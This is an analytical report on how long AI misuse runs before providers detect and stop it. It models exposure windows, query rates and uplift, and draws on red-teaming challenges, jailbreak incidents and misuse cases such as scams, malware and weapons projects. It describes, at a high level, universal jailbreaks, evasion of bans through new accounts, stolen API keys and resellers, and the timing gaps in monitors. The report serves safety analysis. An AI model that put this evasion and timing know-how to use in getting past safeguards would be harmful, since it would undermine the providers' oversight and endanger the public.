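# How much harm AI misuse does before it is detected and stopped

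## The stages between the first misuse and the cut-off

AI misuse means using an AI model to cause or prepare harm, for example by writing malicious software, running a fraud or developing a weapon. Most people reach the strongest models over the internet, through providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Every question and answer passes through the provider's computers, which gives the provider controls that the maker of a downloadable program lacks: it can refuse a request, record the conversation, close the account or change the model.

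*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as the technical measures developers use to keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Some work before an answer reaches the user, but others work afterwards and leave an interval in which a misuser keeps receiving answers the provider would not knowingly give. The interval starts with the first harmful answer and ends when the provider closes the account or repairs the weakness. The harm depends in part on how long the interval lasts and how much the misuser can do in that time.

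### Jailbreaks and classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past this training and any other safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the user usually wraps a forbidden request in additional text that tricks the system into answering. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one works on most questions in a field. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days worked on almost any forbidden subject. Someone with a long project wants a universal jailbreak because otherwise he has to find a new trick for every question. People keep finding universal jailbreaks. CNAS reports that the AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April 2026, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5*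 (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against them.

Providers use classifiers, programs that are often AI models themselves, to sort requests and answers into harmful and harmless. In real-time blocking, also called synchronous monitoring, a classifier checks a request or an answer before the user receives it and can withhold it. In log review, also called asynchronous or offline monitoring, software or people examine stored conversations after the answers have gone out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an offline monitor performs better because it can use more time and computing power, but it cannot intervene right away. Both kinds of monitoring sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content. For Fable 5, a Claude model that came out in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many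 requests that were probably innocent, accepting that this would annoy honest users, in order to miss fewer harmful requests.

### One case, day by day

In this invented example, a man with a basic science degree wants to build a weapon but could not do it alone. He finds a universal jailbreak for a well-known model on an internet forum. He needs forty useful answers and gets five a day.

| Moment | Days since the first answer | What happens | Useful answers he holds |
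|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | 0 | The model gives the first harmful answer | 1 |
| Thursday, 9:00 | 3 | Log review raises the first flag | 15 |
| Friday, 9:00 | 4 | A human reviewer confirms the misuse | 20 |
| Saturday, 9:00 | 5 | The provider bans the account | 25 |
| Next Thursday, 9:00 | 10 | The provider patches the jailbreak | 25, unless he has opened another account |

A flag is any signal that the provider could act on. Here it comes three days late because the provider finds the misuse only in its logs. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to repair jailbreaks quickly, also assumes that misuse is found this way and gives reasons why a provider might have to accept this: users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, checking every answer a second time takes computing power, and human review is slow.

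A day passes between flag and confirmation because flags are often wrong. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic combines automated detection with human review and looks at patterns of violations before it warns a user or, in severe cases, terminates the account, so a ban may need more than one flag. The patch, a change to the model or its classifiers that stops a known jailbreak for every account, takes longest in this example. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting the classifiers often takes one to ten days, and that fixing a more basic weakness exposed by an attack may take weeks to months.

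The *exposure window* is the time from the first harmful answer delivered until the account or technique stops working. It consists of the *detection delay*, from that answer to the first flag the provider could act on, and the *enforcement delay* (*d*), from that flag to the ban, suspension or patch that ends access. For this man's account, the detection delay is three days and the enforcement delay is two, so the exposure window is five days.

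The *query rate*, *r*, is the number of harmful queries the attacker gets answered per day, here five. The *queries needed*, *n*, is the number of useful harmful answers he must collect before the model has given him meaningful help, here forty. The *time to uplift*, *n*/*r*, is how long this takes if nothing interferes, here eight days. The *flag probability*, *p*, is the chance that one harmful query raises a flag. A lower *p* tends to let more queries through before the first flag, which lengthens the detection delay.

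Dividing *n* by *r* assumes that every answered query is useful, which overestimates the attacker. Anthropic found in its tests that jailbreaks usually made the model less capable, so its answers lacked details that an unguarded model would have given. An attacker with a poor jailbreak therefore has to repeat questions or ask more of them.

### The account window and the jailbreak window

This story has two exposure windows, which people often confuse. The account window covers misuse by one account and ends when that account is banned. The jailbreak window covers all use of the technique, from the first time someone got a harmful answer with the prompt from the forum, possibly weeks before that Monday, until the patch five days after the ban. Until then, anyone who has read the forum can use the jailbreak from any number of accounts.

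Suppose the banned man opens a second account on Saturday and continues at five answers a day. He already has twenty-five answers and needs fifteen more, which he has by Monday evening. If the provider takes three days to flag the second account, as it did with the first, the flag arrives on Tuesday morning, after he has finished. The provider's records would show two accounts, neither of which received forty answers. But *n* is the total number of answers the person holds, including those from his first account.

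The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is for the banned user to return. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) treats bans and patches as separate safeguards for this kind of reason. Its hypothetical developer checks users' identities, so that a banned novice has trouble registering again, and has a separate team of testers measure how much time an attacker loses to a ban. Where registration takes two minutes and an email address, an attacker loses almost no time, and only the patch provides meaningful protection.

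In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on one day out of every five to ten, or less. This is a share of time, so we would also need the length of the longest windows to know how quickly someone could exploit them. If jailbreaks were available a tenth of the time, that could mean one day in every ten. The man in the example would then need about ten weeks to collect his forty answers, even if he found each new jailbreak on the day it appeared. It could also mean five weeks in a row once a year, in which case he would finish in eight days.

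A provider can also close a jailbreak window without a patch by switching the model off. Anthropic had to do this with Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The window was open for at most three days, but legitimate users lost access for more than two weeks.

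### Uplift and the central comparison

Whether those three days mattered depends on uplift, meaning how much more likely, faster or larger the AI model makes a harmful project than other available tools would. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else could, it would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. A model that finds the same flaw today gives an attacker none, because every security scanner already detects it.

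The choice of baseline can therefore decide the result, and even documents from the same company use different baselines. The draft scale compares the model with the tools available at the time. The 2025 safeguards report compares it with the tools attackers would have had in 2023. This standard is stricter because help that other AI models have since begun to offer still counts as added harm. Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave little uplift, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. The test is relevant, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, described the severity as contested between Anthropic and the government.

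Uplift also defines *n*. In the example, forty answers is the point at which the man's project becomes meaningfully more dangerous than it would have been with a search engine, a textbook and any other AI models he can use. If those sources would have served him equally well, no number of answers from this model produces uplift, and the length of the window hardly matters.

Where uplift is real, the central comparison is between the exposure window and the time to uplift. The window has to be shorter, so that the defender acts before the attacker has collected enough. In the example, with one account and no way back in, the provider succeeds because the exposure window is five days and the time to uplift is eight. If the man gets ten answers a day instead of five, his time to uplift falls to four days, and the provider is too late even though it responds just as quickly.

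### Why a reactive safeguard needs the comparison

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk in a stated setting is below a stated level. The idea predates current AI models, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, whatever anyone asks of it. Once it can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk below the stated level, as the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues does.

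When a safeguard blocks answers in real time, the developer can rest much of its argument on how often the block holds. Log review with bans acts only after the attacker has received some answers, so the developer can argue only that he received too few to matter. To support that claim, it needs estimates of *n* and *r* as well as its own delays. Even if it bans misusers within two days of a flag, the attacker may have finished by then.

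By May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, reflected the same reasoning. It required the company to find and fix jailbreaks ["promptly enough"](#) to keep the system from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm.

How quickly a developer must respond depends on how fast the attacker can make progress. After consulting outside experts, Anthropic assumed that a would-be weapon builder needs dozens of queries over weeks if not months, and a patch within ten days looks fast against such an attacker. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to respond. They call that figure arbitrary and say it is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem. Peng and colleagues expect quick repair to work best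 where an attacker needs sustained use of the model, and they warn against relying on it alone where a single answer can do substantial damage.

The weakest step in this reasoning is the assumption that someone with a long project also needs a long time to collect answers from the model. Anthropic concedes that a non-expert might get a useful plan from the model quickly and then spend weeks carrying it out without further help. The company has no confident view of how likely this is, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. If the man in the example could collect his forty answers in one afternoon, his time to uplift would be a few hours, no matter how many months of laboratory work followed, and Saturday's ban would come almost five days too late.

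## Which harms stop when access stops

The value of a late ban depends on how the harm grows while access lasts. A ban that comes five days too late to stop someone from building a weapon may still prevent a lot of harm from a scammer, who needs to keep using the model.

### Three shapes of harm

The total harm an attacker has done after *t* days of access, *H*(*t*), can grow as a step, a straight line or a curve with diminishing returns.

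When harm follows a step function, there is none until the attacker has collected *n* useful answers, and then the full harm, *V*, occurs at once. The man who needs forty answers is the obvious example. He still has to build his weapon after he has the answers, so *V* is the expected damage from the project they make possible.

If harm grows in a straight line, the attacker does the same harm, *h*, every day, so *H*(*t*) = *h* × *t*. A fraud that takes in a steady sum each day follows this pattern. If returns diminish, the first days add the most harm. For example, if *H*(*t*) = *V* × (1 − 2^(−*t*)), half the total harm, *V*, comes on the first day, and each later day adds half as much as the day before. A thief who empties the most valuable databases first would do harm in roughly this way.

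Suppose that each attacker plans a ten-day operation and that the provider's ban ends his access for good. The ban then prevents the following share of the planned harm:

| Ban at the end of | Straight line | Diminishing returns | Step complete on day 2 | Step complete on day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Day 3 | 70% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Day 5 | 50% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
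| Day 9 | 10% | under 1% | 0% | 0% |

A ban on day 3 prevents 70% of the fraud's harm, which accrues steadily over ten days, but none of a step harm that was complete on day 2. A provider that speeds up its bans from day 5 to day 3 prevents 70% of the fraud's harm instead of 50%. The faster ban makes no difference to either step harm, because one is already complete and a ban on day 5 would have prevented the other anyway.

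In practice the day of the ban varies, since detection is partly a matter of luck. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that the attacker still has access at time *t*, and let *h*(*t*) be the harm he does per day at that moment. Multiplying the two and adding up over time gives the expected harm:

expected harm = ∫ *h*(*t*) × *S*(*t*) dt

For steady harm, *h* is constant, so the expected harm is *h* times the integral of *S*(*t*), which is the average exposure window. For a step, all the harm falls at the time to uplift, *n*/*r*, so the expected harm is *V* × *S*(*n*/*r*). This depends on the chance that the attacker still has access at that time, not on the average exposure window.

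Two providers might both take three days on average to ban a misuser. One bans every misuser on day 3, while the other bans half on day 1 and half on day 5. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the total is the same for both providers. If the harm instead happens all at once on day 2, the first provider prevents none of it and the second prevents half. If it happens all at once on day 4, the first provider prevents all of it and the second still prevents only half. A published average response time is therefore enough to estimate the damage from a steady fraud, but not from a weapons project.

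The sharp step is a simplification, because nobody knows *n* exactly and thirty-nine answers are surely of some use. Clymer and colleagues instead use a smooth curve that gives a novice's probability of success as a function of the time he has spent on the project. They average it over how long different novices are willing to persist, then multiply by the number of attempts and the damage per success. In this calculation a lasting ban has the same effect as the novice giving up, since either way he stops gaining from the model. A lasting ban on day 3 would come in time, but that result depends largely on their assumption that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks.

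### Which misuse has which shape

The shapes correspond to two kinds of harm. *Irrecoverable information harm* comes from what the attacker already has, such as instructions or stolen files, which a ban does not take away. *Continuing operational harm* comes from an ongoing operation, and a ban stops it only to the extent that the operation still needs the model.

| Kind of misuse | Main shape | What remains after a ban |
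|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Step | The answers and any software built with them |
| Live intrusion | A series of steps, one per victim | Passwords and hidden ways back in |
| Stolen data | Step | The data |
| Malware | A line that can continue after the ban | The program, until someone removes it |
| Scams | Straight line | The money already taken |
| Copied model outputs | Diminishing returns | The answers and any model trained on them |

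Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are not a representative sample of misuse. The company could also usually see only what happened on its own service.

Scams come closest to the straight line, where each day of access adds about the same amount of harm. A Chinese app studio ran more than twenty dating apps on which Claude played invented people whom users believed to be real. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 170,000 a day, and each day without the model would have prevented about that many. But the studio already used other companies' models for smaller jobs,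 such as suggesting replies to its human workers. If it could have moved the conversations to one of those models, the messages would have resumed after a short break.

Some AI companies collect a stronger model's answers in bulk to train their own, a practice called distillation. The returns seem to diminish as they collect more answers. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign that it attributes to Alibaba. It also found in its own research that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than such campaigns collected. This suggests, but does not prove, that later exchanges added less than earlier ones and that a ban in July would have prevented little of the harm.

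When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in that campaign, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. The percentages in the first table hold only if banned users do not return. If the provider bans the steady fraudster on day 3 and he returns on day 5, he loses two days out of ten, and the ban prevents 20% of the harm instead of 70%. If he has no fixed end date and finishes two days later, the ban prevents none of the harm.

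Intrusions can do harm all at once or over time. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money for not publishing it, in one case went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. A ban the next day would have been too late to help that victim. But the group also moved from software suppliers to their customers, and one member took data belonging to about 200 customers through a single supplier. Across that many victims, harm builds up more gradually, so a ban halfway through spares those the attackers have not yet reached. The group also created new passwords and backdoors in its victims' systems. These keep working after the AI provider closes the account, and only the victims can disable them.

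Malware can likewise outlast the account that helped write it. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malicious programs against antivirus products and rebuild any that were recognised. A ban ends the rebuilding, but copies already on victims' computers keep running. Antivirus companies can then update their products to detect these copies, which no longer change. This may take a while to protect victims, because some of the group's software also blocked security updates on infected machines. The group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. A job that does not call the model can continue until the victim cancels the tokens.

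Weapons development is not a pure step, because a builder whose first attempt fails still has a use for the model. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, which the ban could not remove. But the group had also test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours had asked Claude what went wrong. The ban ended this help, at least on those accounts. A ban after the fortieth answer may therefore be worth more than the zero in the table.

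AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with tools such as email, can complete a harmful step within a single session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a *harm window* that runs from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carries out the attacker's goal. Unlike the exposure window, the harm window can end while the attacker still has access. In one of the paper's simulated sessions, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Even an immediate ban after a flag at message 71 would be too late to prevent that harm.

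Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on sessions in which a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag inside the harm window in 33–50% of the harmful sessions. Most of the misplaced flags came too early. An early flag can still prevent the harm, though it may interrupt a session in which nothing harmful has happened yet. The sessions were synthetic, and the researchers warn that good results on them don't show how well the monitors would catch attackers who deliberately try to evade them.

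### Whether leaked information is beyond recall

Nobody can recall stolen data, and Pramod and colleagues use such data as their example of why a late flag may not be enough. But some stolen data lose their value when the victim acts. For example, a company can cancel an access token, and a bank can replace a card. Other data, such as records of people's past political opinions, stay harmful because the victims cannot change them. A French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties took about 140,000 records that included such opinions, and he built a search engine in which anyone could look up people linked to the movement he opposed.

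Weapons knowledge stays with the attacker too, but a physical project may need months of work after the last answer. In that time someone else can stop it, provided that they hear of it. This adds a factor to the formula for a step:

expected harm = *V* × *S*(*n*/*r*) × (1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the probability that the authorities stop the project after the attacker has all his answers. Suppose the provider reports 80% of such cases and can name the right person in half of those, and the authorities then stop half of the projects in time. With these invented numbers, *q* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2, so reporting the attacker prevents a fifth of the expected harm even when the ban comes too late to prevent any. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues reports the worst offenders to the authorities after a human review, but the formula for its risk has no term for an arrest, so it overstates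 the risk if such reports work.

A case from Canada shows that a provider can have months to act after flagging a user and fail to use them. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user whom its systems had flagged for possible violence. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that this user, an 18-year-old, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

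OpenAI had not told the police. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had sent the account to human review but found no "credible and imminent planning". It has since loosened its criteria for reporting, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It would report the same account today. OpenAI found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. Eight months was long enough for a police visit, though nobody can know whether one would have prevented the attack.

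Reports from AI companies can reach the police quickly. On September 26, 2026, a user in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Anthropic's reviewers reported her, and court records list a felony charge dated September 30 (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*). Another user talked to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill. An arrest does not show that the person would have carried out the threat. Not every report leads to an arrest, and police neither arrested nor charged a user who had threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

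We cannot tell from these cases how large *q* is. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company published no baseline. To estimate *q*, we would also need to know how many dangerous users OpenAI missed and what the police did with the referrals.

Reviewers also have to recognise intent. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher cited in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, says current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. The law does not clearly require a report either. Therapists in some places must warn potential victims of a credible threat, but the law professor Bryan Choi says current law does not recognise the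 same special relationship between a chatbot and its user.

The main objection to relying on reports is that the provider has to know who the person is. The activist who attacked European parties worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that paying customers' software uses to connect to the model, so his requests appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. Anthropic also found a reseller relaying requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. One of them had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic could not identify that customer from the account's registration, which used a randomly generated email address.

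Users sometimes reveal incriminating information in the conversation itself. One researcher shared documents with Claude that showed Anthropic his work on toxins was part of a state-supported programme. Anthropic does not claim that he or the other scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and it notes that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated attacker. The users a provider can most easily report may therefore be the less capable ones.

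Even correctly identifying the people responsible may not help if the government that would have to act is funding their work. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a state-sponsored grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that served dozens of researchers, banned the accounts behind it and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research results.

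## How many queries and how much time an attacker needs

The man who needed forty answers and got five a day is invented, and so are both numbers. For real attackers, researchers have to estimate three stretches of time. An attacker searches for a way past the safeguards, collects useful answers and then uses them. If he finishes each task before he starts the next, then

total time = search time + *n*/*r* + working time

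where *n*/*r* is the time to uplift.

Developers estimate the search time by red-teaming: they invite people to attack the safeguards and record how long they take. To estimate *n* and *r*, they ask experts or watch how novices use a model. Working time is the hardest to estimate because nobody can let volunteers build a weapon, so researchers use harmless laboratory tasks or have specialists grade written plans. In practice the three stretches of time overlap, and much of the uncertainty about *n* comes from not knowing by how much.

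### Finding a way past the safeguards

Anthropic measured the search in a public challenge and reported the results in May 2025. Red-teamers tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader compared each answer with a list of expected details and gave the red-teamers feedback. In an earlier study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the grader was told to accept an answer only if it covered a minimum number of listed topics, and to consider whether it offered concrete steps.

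Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they took 50 hours on average. At two hours a day, 50 hours of work would take 25 days.

The 50-hour average covers only the four people who succeeded. The other 335 stopped before finishing, and nobody knows how long they would have needed or whether they would ever have succeeded, so 50 hours is too low an estimate for a typical member of the group. But a universal jailbreak has to be found only once, so the relevant figure for public jailbreaks is how long the quickest skilled person takes. If one of the four had posted the method on a forum, everyone else would have needed only enough time to find the post.

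The red-teamers also had feedback from the grader, which an attacker lacks. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of it. An attacker with a basic science degree often cannot tell a complete answer from one with a serious gap, so he would either take longer or settle for answers that don't work.

The figures come from earlier classifiers, which Anthropic never used in its products. The ones it deployed in 2025 were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests, and the company warned that they might be easier to beat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer generation. Other companies' models can take less than 33 hours to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

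In the challenge, even red-teamers who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active effort to answer the eighth. A classifier can therefore lower *r* as well as delay the first answer. At three hours each, forty answers would take 120 hours, or fifteen eight-hour days instead of the eight days in the example. This estimate is rough because the attacker might get faster with practice, and Anthropic notes that some questions are easier to get past the classifiers than others.

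### How much a jailbroken answer is worth

Anthropic also compared the quality of the answers. The table shows the average number of expected details in jailbroken answers that passed, then in answers from the same kind of model without safeguards. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Question | Jailbroken answers | Pass mark | Unguarded model | Jailbroken as share of unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
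| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

Over all eight questions, the jailbroken answers had about 69% as many of the expected details as the unguarded model's answers. Much of this gap may have little to do with the jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledges that the red-teamers moved on as soon as they passed, and most of their scores are just above the pass mark. On question 2, where the pass mark was close to the unguarded model's score, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model. On the other hand, the averages leave out every jailbroken answer that failed.

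The gap's effect on *n* depends on which details are missing. If they are missing at random, the attacker can ask again, and needs about 58 answers instead of 40, which takes nearly twelve days at five answers a day. If the classifier removes the same crucial detail every time, asking again does not help.

Anthropic tested one jailbreak in a trial with 24 novices, who had backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it had three days for the task and the others had two. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit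 from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less.

### Collecting the answers

Anthropic's assumption that an attacker needs dozens of queries over weeks if not months rests on expert judgement. The company consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, among others, and drew on a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If "dozens" means 24 to 96 queries, and "weeks if not months" means three to twelve weeks, *r* is between one query every three or four days and about five a day.

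This rate is very slow for someone typing questions into a chatbot. It makes sense only if the attacker works on the project between questions, trying something and coming back when he gets stuck. Anthropic argues that someone who spends weeks or months on a project is far more likely to benefit from sustained advice than from a short interaction. That is plausible, but Anthropic concedes that a non-expert might still get a quick plan, and it says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance.

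The company's own trial gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, because novices with the unguarded model wrote much better plans within two days than the internet group did. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found large gains within hours. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours per task. Access to several mid-2025 models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16.

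In that study, almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so their search time was close to zero. But these were test questions, and Anthropic points out that one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, leaves out some clearly hazardous information. Someone who asks directly for help with a weapon should expect more resistance. The models gave no measurable advantage on the longest task, for which every participant received the key scientific paper. A flaw in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result harder to interpret, but it fits the idea that uplift depends on what the attacker already has.

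A much larger planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine and others used an unreleased model. A third group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans improved by this standard. After changes to the model's training and filters, a retest found no material uplift in radiological plans.

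For biology, the results of Anthropic's trial and this study seem to conflict on whether a day or two with a model is enough. The studies used different models, tasks and graders, so the conflict may not be real. In both, participants only wrote plans, and a good grade is only a prediction that the plan would work.

An attacker can ask some questions in advance, but others come up only when something goes wrong. Suppose 25 of the forty answers are for planning and fifteen for troubleshooting, and an experiment fails every three days. He can collect the planning answers in an afternoon, but the troubleshooting answers will take him 45 days, however fast the model replies. If he needs all forty, a five-day exposure window stops him. If the 25 planning answers already make the project meaningfully more dangerous, *n* is 25, and he has them before the first log review. The planning trials are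 weak evidence about which case is true, because nobody in them had to do the laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model's help to do laboratory work he could not otherwise do, according to one of the designers of a laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

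*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on that trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial provides almost no evidence about search time.

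The researchers decided in advance to judge the models by how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis added after the fact, and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. People with models got further through most of the procedures and succeeded at growing cells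 about six days earlier. They did worse at assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies.

The results also surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, they predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Anthropic's "dozens of queries" is also an expert judgement about novices. If experts overestimate how well novices use models, the true *n* for a novice may be higher than dozens.

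Hong and colleagues logged both prompts and time to completion, so their trial is the most useful of these for estimating *n* and *r*. The novices who had models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so those with models sent roughly 850 prompts each, and about 95% of them did not complete the core tasks.

The rate matters too, because it is far above what Anthropic's assumption implies. The following table gives the time to uplift, *n*/*r*, if every query yields a useful answer:

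| Useful answers needed (*n*) | One a day | Five a day | 23 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| 40 | 40 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| 96 | 96 days | 19 days | 4 days |

At 23 a day, an attacker could collect between 24 and 96 answers within the example's five-day exposure window. Not every prompt yields a useful answer, but the participants worked only four hours a day and had no reason to hurry, because they knew the model would still be available the next morning. Someone who expects a ban would ask as much as possible as early as possible, and software can send queries much faster than a person can type them.

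We cannot infer *n* from the logs by checking whether heavier users did better. In the cell-growing task, they did not do significantly better, but the estimate is so imprecise that heavier use could have helped a good deal or done some harm. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. To measure *n*, researchers would have to randomly assign novices different limits on the number of answers, such as ten, fifty or no limit. None of these trials did this; they gave people a fixed amount of time and graded what they had at the end.

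### Why a trial of 2025 models does not settle *n* today

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites work showing that newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A novice may still be unable to follow accurate guidance, and both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But better models give wrong sequences and wrong supplies less often, so *n* should have fallen where such mistakes were the obstacle.

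People in the trial asked questions and did the work themselves, but AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. An attacker might then give one instruction instead of asking thirty questions. A provider that counts the user's messages would see a much smaller *n*, even though the agent does the same work.

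The value of *n* also depends on the person. The same review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The people who turn up in misuse reports may differ even more from the trial's participants. All five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scientists may need only a few answers to get past a specific obstacle, but they may also gain less from each answer, because they could have found many of them themselves.

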